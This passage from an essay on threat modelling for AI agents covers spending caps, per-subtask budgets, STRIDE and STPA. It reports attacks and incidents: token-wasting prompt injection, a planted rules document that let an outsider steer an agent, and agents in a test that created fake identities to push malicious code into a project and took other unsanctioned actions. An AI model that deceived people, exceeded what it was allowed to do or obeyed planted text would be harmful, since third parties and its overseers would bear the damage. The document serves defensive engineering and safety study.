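| Context growth | Increase from one prompt to the next | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first prompt if the increase exceeds 2,000 tokens |
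| Recursion | Tool use | 5 rounds in a row, 3 calls per round and 15 calls in total |
| Total spending | Cost so far at list prices | $0.10 |

The limits stop different attacks. A tool that returns a huge document triggers the growth limit. Padding that grows slowly can stay below that limit but eventually reaches the recursion or prompt-size limit. An attack that makes the model write a lot may hardly change the input, so the spending limit has to stop it.

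Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks against all three levels, and the limits stopped every one. A recorded attacker can't react to a defence, so the team also built seven sequences to avoid particular limits. The moderate setting stopped these too, at a cost of at most $0.105 each. Spending slightly overshot the limit because the harness, like Ye and Tan's system, can check only between calls. In separate live tests, the limits stopped 23 of 25 attacks, and a provider's own cap on request size blocked the other two.

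The limits did less well on ordinary work. The growth limit wrongly triggered in only 2 of 1,050 harmless runs, but the moderate recursion limit interrupted all 60 harmless workflows of 8 to 12 steps. It would also stop the 20-call run in the example. The researchers then changed the rule to allow more rounds as long as the context was not growing suspiciously. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 workflows, although the spending limit still stopped seven.

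#### Who has to set the limits

Zhang and colleagues also looked for such limits in public MCP servers and related connection software. They read the full code of 95 randomly chosen projects and found at least one working safeguard in 17. Only one project limited cost, and none had all four kinds of limit.

These numbers don't show that 78 of the 95 projects leave their users unprotected. A tool server can limit how often a client calls it or how much text it returns, but it usually can't see the conversation history or the model bill. The maintainers of MCP's Python software kit closed the researchers' report of the problem, replying that limiting what returns to the model is the host application's job. Zhang and colleagues agree that the limits belong in the harness. A developer who connects an agent to a public server therefore shouldn't rely on the server to limit spending. Even if the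 server has a safeguard, an attacker who takes it over can switch the safeguard off.

### A budget for each part of a task

A spending limit that covers the whole task lets one bad tool return use up the money for everything else. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, instead give each part of a task its own budget. (This is a different team from the one behind *DeLoop*.) Their system works as follows:

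1. Before the agent starts, trusted code divides the task into fixed subtasks. The agent can change its plan within a subtask but can't create new ones.
2. Each subtask receives a token budget once, based on how much similar harmless tasks have used. Retrying or restarting doesn't renew it.
3. Before each model call, a gateway reserves enough tokens for the whole prompt and the longest reply allowed. If the budget can't cover both, the call doesn't happen. The gateway returns whatever the call doesn't use.
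4. When the agent finishes a subtask, trusted code checks the result in the underlying business system, such as the order records. The agent's own report doesn't count.
5. The next subtask starts with a short, structured summary in place of the old conversation.

Reserving tokens in step 3 prevents the overshoot that Zhang and colleagues saw. Starting fresh in step 5 has the same effect as splitting the 40-call run in the example.

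The system also sets aside 10% of the total budget for recovery. If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, trusted code can rebuild a clean context from verified facts and let the agent try again. All subtasks share this reserve, with at most three attempts per task, so an attacker can't increase the budget by causing more failures.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks in areas such as air travel, retail and telecoms, and compared it with an agent that had the same subtasks but no budgets. Without an attack, both agents completed 76% of tasks with Qwen3.8-Flash, and average token use differed by 0.2%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the system completed 86% of tasks, compared with 83% for the comparison agent. The next table shows the Qwen results at the highest strength of each attack.

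| Attack | Tokens per task without budgets | Tokens per task with budgets | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One very large tool return | 912,800 | About 211,000 | Down 3 percentage points |
| Padding added up to four times | 274,700 | 212,800 | Down 14 points, from 57% to 43% |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | Up 5 points, from 43% to 48% |

The savings were largest for the attack that wasted the most tokens. The budgets had little waste to prevent from false errors, because there were only four and they were short. Against padding, the budgets saved 22.5% of the tokens, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it would have without the budgets.

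This design suits work that a company can describe in advance and check in a database. Travel booking fits because trusted code can look up whether the reservation exists. An open-ended research task would be hard to divide into fixed subtasks, and no database can confirm that the agent has finished.

### The cost of a hard cap

A hard cap limits overspending by interrupting the task, but an attacker may want that interruption too. Kelly and colleagues had already noticed this with serverless functions, where timeouts and request limits can turn a denial of wallet back into an ordinary denial of service. An attacker who wanted to stop Alice's company from booking trips would succeed if every booking reached its limit and failed.

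Caps don't necessarily stop the overspending attack either. Zhou and colleagues found that agents still completed most attacked queries under tight limits on tokens or tool calls, while using as much of the allowance as they could. The cap made the maximum loss predictable, but the company still paid for waste up to that amount.

An interruption does much less damage when the agent can recover from it. In tests by Chen and colleagues, task success across all strengths of the three attacks was between 55% and 64% with their recovery reserve, and between 21% and 31% without it. A harness that simply stops when it reaches a strict budget may therefore give an attacker most of what a denial-of-service attack would.

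A cap set only slightly above normal use can also interrupt legitimate work, because the last steps of a run are the most expensive. Suppose a typical booking takes the 20 calls in the example, and a team sets the cap at twice the usual input. The cap then allows only 28 calls, not 40.

Zhang and colleagues saw the same problem in 24 harmless workflows with ten milestones each. Under a fixed cap of $0.10, the agent completed 13, and the cap interrupted nine others after the ninth milestone. When the cap instead rose to $0.13 and then $0.16 as trusted code confirmed progress, the agent completed 22 workflows, and the cap interrupted none.

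The fixed cap was cheaper than the rising cap per session, averaging $0.099 against $0.113, but more expensive per completed workflow, at about $0.18 against $0.12. The rising cap also allowed more spending overall, so the experiment can't show whether checking progress helped or whether a fixed cap of $0.16 would have done as well. A fixed cap at that level would be simpler, but it would let an attack spend the full amount without making any progress.

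The scope of a cap matters as much as its size. If Alice's company had only a monthly limit for all its agents, one compromised tool could exhaust it and stop everyone's bookings. A limit on each task would confine the damage to that task, but an attacker could repeat the attack in thousands of sessions, as with the downloads that filled a disk. The company could also total the tokens each tool adds across all sessions, then disconnect the tool responsible and let the agents keep using the others.

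## Where the assumptions of software threat modelling fail for agents

A spending cap works without anyone having to predict what the model will do, because ordinary code enforces it. Threat modelling for ordinary software usually relies more on prediction. It assumes that components behave predictably, that each has one role, that harm comes from an adversary, that a team can list threats one at a time, and that the system diagram stays accurate. Large programs have never fully met all five assumptions, but agents fall much further short of them.

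### Predictable components

An ordinary program that passes a test will normally pass it again. A language model, as Microsoft points out, can produce different outputs from the same input, so a team has to consider a range of behaviour that includes rare but severe failures.

Testing narrows that range slowly. Suppose Alice's assistant completes 1,000 test bookings without once paying the wrong hotel. If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

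(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 trials, the limit is about 0.3%. The true rate might be zero, but the tests can't rule out a rate of 3,000 wrong payments per million bookings. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a complication in a procedure.

To lower the limit to one in a million, the team would need three million clean trials, and it would have to start again whenever the provider updated the model. The calculation also assumes that the test bookings resemble real ones, but an attacker will look for inputs the tests missed.

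#### Multiplying impact by likelihood

Risk managers have traditionally ranked threats by multiplying impact by likelihood. Microsoft rejects this method for systems used on a massive scale, because an event that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. Suppose a wrong payment costs $10,000 and happens once in a million bookings. The product is only one cent per booking, but a service with a billion daily bookings would lose $10 million a day.

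Microsoft therefore ranks threats by impact and uses likelihood to decide how to respond. Human reviewers may be able to handle a rare, severe failure, but a frequent one needs an automatic control.

A team can calculate its expected annual loss by multiplying the cost of a failure by the expected number of failures per year, but only if it knows the failure rate. After 1,000 clean trials, the expected loss in this example could be anything from nothing to $30 per booking, so a ranking based on it would mostly reflect a guess. The problem is less serious at a smaller scale, but it remains. If Alice's employer made 2,000 bookings a year, a failure rate at the 0.3% limit would mean about six wrong payments.

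#### Controls that don't depend on the model

The best reply is that the model doesn't have to be predictable if the controls around it are. The dispatcher in Alice's system stops after eight messages to the hotel agent, whatever the model writes. A programmer can check that limit by reading the dispatcher's code, but can't check the model's behaviour this way. Microsoft also recommends controls that aim to limit the damage if the model misunderstands what someone wants.

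This works when code can recognise a forbidden action, but it doesn't help much when the harm comes from the content of an answer. If the assistant confidently misstates a hotel's refund policy and Alice believes it, no tool call has broken a rule. Microsoft counts such overreliance as a failure that a threat model should cover, but the team still has to estimate a failure rate for this kind of harm.

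### One role per component

Alice's assistant acts as a user when it logs in to the payment service, as a process when it compares flights, and as a data store when it recalls her seat preference. With STRIDE per element, the shape a team chooses for the assistant in the diagram affects which threats they look for.

The right level of trust in an agent also varies by process. Bishop Fox notes that the same agent may be a trusted insider for one process and a potentially malicious outsider for another. Some organisations therefore start by treating their own agents as insider threats.

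Defenders of STRIDE can reply that the problem comes from a badly drawn diagram. The team in the worked example avoided the problem by dividing the assistant into parts with one role each. Bishop Fox itself recommends STRIDE for the overall system and MAESTRO for a closer look at the agent.

*PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) offers a smaller addition, a STRIDE-like list for only the parts of a system that use a language model. It leaves out anything that ordinary threat modelling should catch. Shostack's colleague Dandy explains why in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*. Engineers who spent an afternoon with one of the longer AI threat catalogues kept finding threats they already knew from STRIDE, and they lost interest. Dandy's evidence comes from her firm's work with clients, and the firm also sells a book on the method, so an independent trial would be useful.

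Dividing the agent solves much of the problem, but the model is still an unusual process. An outsider can use prompt injection to tamper with it through a data flow that the team has authorised, without changing any code.

### Harm without an adversary

Kohnfelder and Garg defined threats broadly enough to include accidents, but most teams start by asking who the attacker is. That question would not have helped much in a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation.

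AISI tested how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the model providers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

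Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that it did so to complete the task. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits, but similar behaviour also occurred in runs with correct instructions. AISI cautions that the events were few, the conditions were unusual, and it is unclear when the agent understood that its actions were real.

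STRIDE's categories still cover what happened, since fake identities are spoofing and malicious code is tampering, whatever the cause. Ordinary security measures also limited the damage. AISI's monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving its network, and the team contained the incident within about an hour. A threat modeller who had asked what an agent could send out of the network might have restricted the agent's access without predicting why it would misuse that access. But a team that listed only its own assets could easily have overlooked the maintainer, who had no connection with the test.

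A model's own judgement is a poor substitute for such restrictions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. According to a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, a language model's explanation of its own mistake is a plausible story, not the actual reason.

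#### What hazard analysis adds

Safety engineers have long studied accidents that nobody intended. One of their main methods is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed and which engineers use in aviation, among other fields. *RL-STPA* (2026) explains that STPA treats accidents as the result of inadequate control, where older methods look for chains of broken components. It has five steps:

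1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw who or what controls each part of the system, with commands going one way and feedback coming back.
3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or too late.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.
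5. Turn the results into safety requirements.

In AISI's test, one command was the decision to allow internet access. It became unsafe once an agent started contacting strangers, and the team needed feedback to know when to withdraw it. AISI had general security monitoring but nothing designed to watch the runs live. It has since decided to tighten network access and add live monitoring. STPA might have led to the same changes before the test, although this is easier to see afterwards.

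*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to a calendar agent. In its example, a user's new appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and accidentally mentions the treatment in its email to the user's colleagues. There is no attacker, and each tool works as designed.

To find such problems, they start with everyone the agent affects, including people who never use it. They list what each person values and ask which behaviour would cause a loss. The user values privacy, so an email must not contain details that are private to someone else. The other attendees value prompt information, so the agent must email each of them after every change to an event. A team using STRIDE would find the privacy rule under information disclosure, but STRIDE has no obvious category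 for an email that the agent fails to send.

Doshi and colleagues then turn both requirements into rules that software outside the agent can enforce. The rules always forbid some flows, require others, allow some without asking, and need the user's confirmation for the rest. They checked a mathematical model of this system with a program that tries every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks in the model without the rules but found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people.

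That guarantee applies to the mathematical model, and it holds for a real product only if every tool labels its data correctly. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software to enforce the rules in working agents. They also limit the method to agents with a narrow task, because precise safety requirements are hard to write for an agent that can do anything.

STPA can also find gaps in record-keeping. *Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) applied it to an AI tool that helps engineers with safety analysis, and found hazards including a model call that nobody logged and a report that was emailed before anyone had resolved its errors. But the paper describes the labour STPA requires as the main obstacle to its wider use. STRIDE is quicker, and its categories are more likely to remind a team about stolen credentials or forged messages. A team could reasonably use STRIDE for the whole system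 and keep STPA for actions that could cause serious harm without an attacker.

### Threats that combine

A threat table lists each threat in its own row, with its own control and perhaps its own owner. When Shapira and colleagues tried to start loops among their OpenClaw agents, they saw a failure that would be hard to describe in separate rows.

On their third attempt, a researcher asked Ash to contact Flux on Discord and compare notes on recent projects. Discord labelled Flux's messages with Flux's user ID, but Flux did not recognise them as its own. It concluded that a second copy of itself was writing them, and began posting its source code in the channel to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash correctly worked out that Flux was reading its own messages, but did nothing about it. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.

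The researcher had hoped to cause a loop, but the request was harmless and nobody used a false identity. A single mistake about who was speaking led to both leaked source code and wasted work. A STRIDE table could list a mistaken identity, a source code leak and an overlong conversation, but the team might assign them to three people and never notice that one could cause the others. A message limit would have shortened the conversation but would not have kept the code private. Having the harness mark each of Flux's messages as Flux's own would probably have been more effective.

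A team using STRIDE can add a column to its table for what each threat might cause next, and can test the whole system as well as its parts. Attack trees also connect separate steps, but they start from an attacker's goal, and Flux's confusion didn't involve one. STPA's loss scenarios may suit such cases better because they can start from an ordinary misunderstanding.

#### Why an agent may notice a problem and leave it

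Ash's inaction resembles what social psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which people in a group are less likely to act because they assume someone else will. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026) looked for the same effect in teams of agents. They compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. Every agent in a team used the same Claude model.

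In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them. The table compares the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs with the share caught by the single agents' programs.

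| Model | Team compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 percentage points lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower |
| Opus 4.1 | About 5 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 point lower |

The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap on this task. The second task was a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, and there Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. Testing one agent, or one team on one task, therefore does not reliably predict how a team will behave on another task.

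In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, to notice harm to patients, or to try to fix it. Averaged across models, single agents scored 24 percentage points higher than teams. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for those three behaviours, the gap fell to about 4 points. This supports diffusion of responsibility as the main cause, but the behaviours were labelled by another model that had access to each run's final score. It had to support every label with a quotation, which reduces but does not remove the risk of bias. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

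Some obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat and having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead, who could change any part of the program, with a written safety specification that every agent received. Together they raised the sepsis score by 32 points over an ordinary team's.

A team can do the same in its threat model by naming one owner for failures that cross several components and requiring a test of the finished system. If the owner is an agent, its power to change every file makes it an attractive target, so the team should also list elevation of privilege through the safety lead as a threat.

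Agents sometimes warn each other. In another of Shapira and colleagues' cases, a researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they later exchanged summaries of their work, Doug warned that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira agreed to refuse such requests in future. A list of threats to each agent would also miss this protective effect.

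### A diagram that goes out of date

Ordinary software changes when somebody releases a new version, so the team can update its diagram then, but an agent can change while it is running. The OpenClaw agents, for example, could rewrite their own instructions.

One agent also stored a link to a "constitution", a document of rules planted by a researcher who didn't own the agent. The researcher could later change the agent's instructions by editing the document, without contacting the agent again. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked. A diagram drawn at the start would have shown neither the document nor the new connection between the agents.

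In AISI's test, the open internet created a similar connection between runs that were set up as independent tests. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found them and reused accounts that the first agent had created.

One answer is to update the threat model automatically. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a tool called TITO, which uses MAESTRO's categories and runs whenever developers change the code, so that the threat model isn't forgotten. This would catch a new tool that a developer adds to the agent, but not a new note in the agent's memory or an edit to an outside document, since neither changes the code.

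For changes during a run, it is safer to stop the agent from departing from the diagram. If the dispatcher allows only connections the team has reviewed, a new tool or destination can't work until somebody approves it. The harness can also keep the agent's instructions in files the agent can read but not change, separate from its memories. Alice's assistant would lose little from these limits because its job is narrow. But people who use an agent like Ash often want it to find and install its own tools, so for them the limits remove much of the benefit.

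In early 2026, agents modified themselves less often than their permissions allowed. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents rarely configured themselves without help and usually asked a person for detailed instructions. More capable models will probably need less help, so a team shouldn't rely on this limitation to keep its diagram of the system accurate.

### What ordinary engineering can fix

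Shapira and colleagues distinguish contingent failures, which better engineering can probably fix, from fundamental ones, which may require a different architecture. They classify prompt injection as fundamental, but accept that some failures are a mix of the two. The table groups the main failures by this distinction.

| Failure | What ordinary engineering can fix | What remains because the model reads one text |
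|---|---|---|
| A false owner gives orders | Check the sender's account before each tool call | Planted text in the real owner's session can still cause a call with the owner's authority |
| One user's notes reach another user | Check each note's audience before the model runs | A permitted note can still contain an instruction |
| Private data goes to an outside service | Use fixed fields and limit where the agent can send data | Untrusted text can still use private facts to influence a permitted choice |
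| An agent runs without stopping | Give all the agents in a task one budget | Planted text can still waste the whole budget |
| A tool's description changes | Keep using the approved version until someone reviews the new one | The approved tool can still return an instruction |
| An agent mistakes its own messages for another's | Mark each message with its true sender | The model can still misjudge who is speaking |

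The middle column supports the view that STRIDE is enough if a team applies it carefully, since every control there is familiar to software engineers and could come from a STRIDE analysis. The remaining failures, in the right-hand column, support the case for new methods because they pass through authorised connections and leave no broken component to find. The controls in the middle column still limit how much damage those failures can do.

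Some failures don't fit in the table because they would happen even if a model could separate instructions from data perfectly. The booking agent that chose the wrong year and the programmers who left an unsafe sepsis classifier alone had all read genuine requests. In AISI's test, the agent was pursuing the task AISI had given it. For these cases, a team needs to ask how an agent could cause harm while following genuine instructions, and STPA suits that question better than a list of attacks does.
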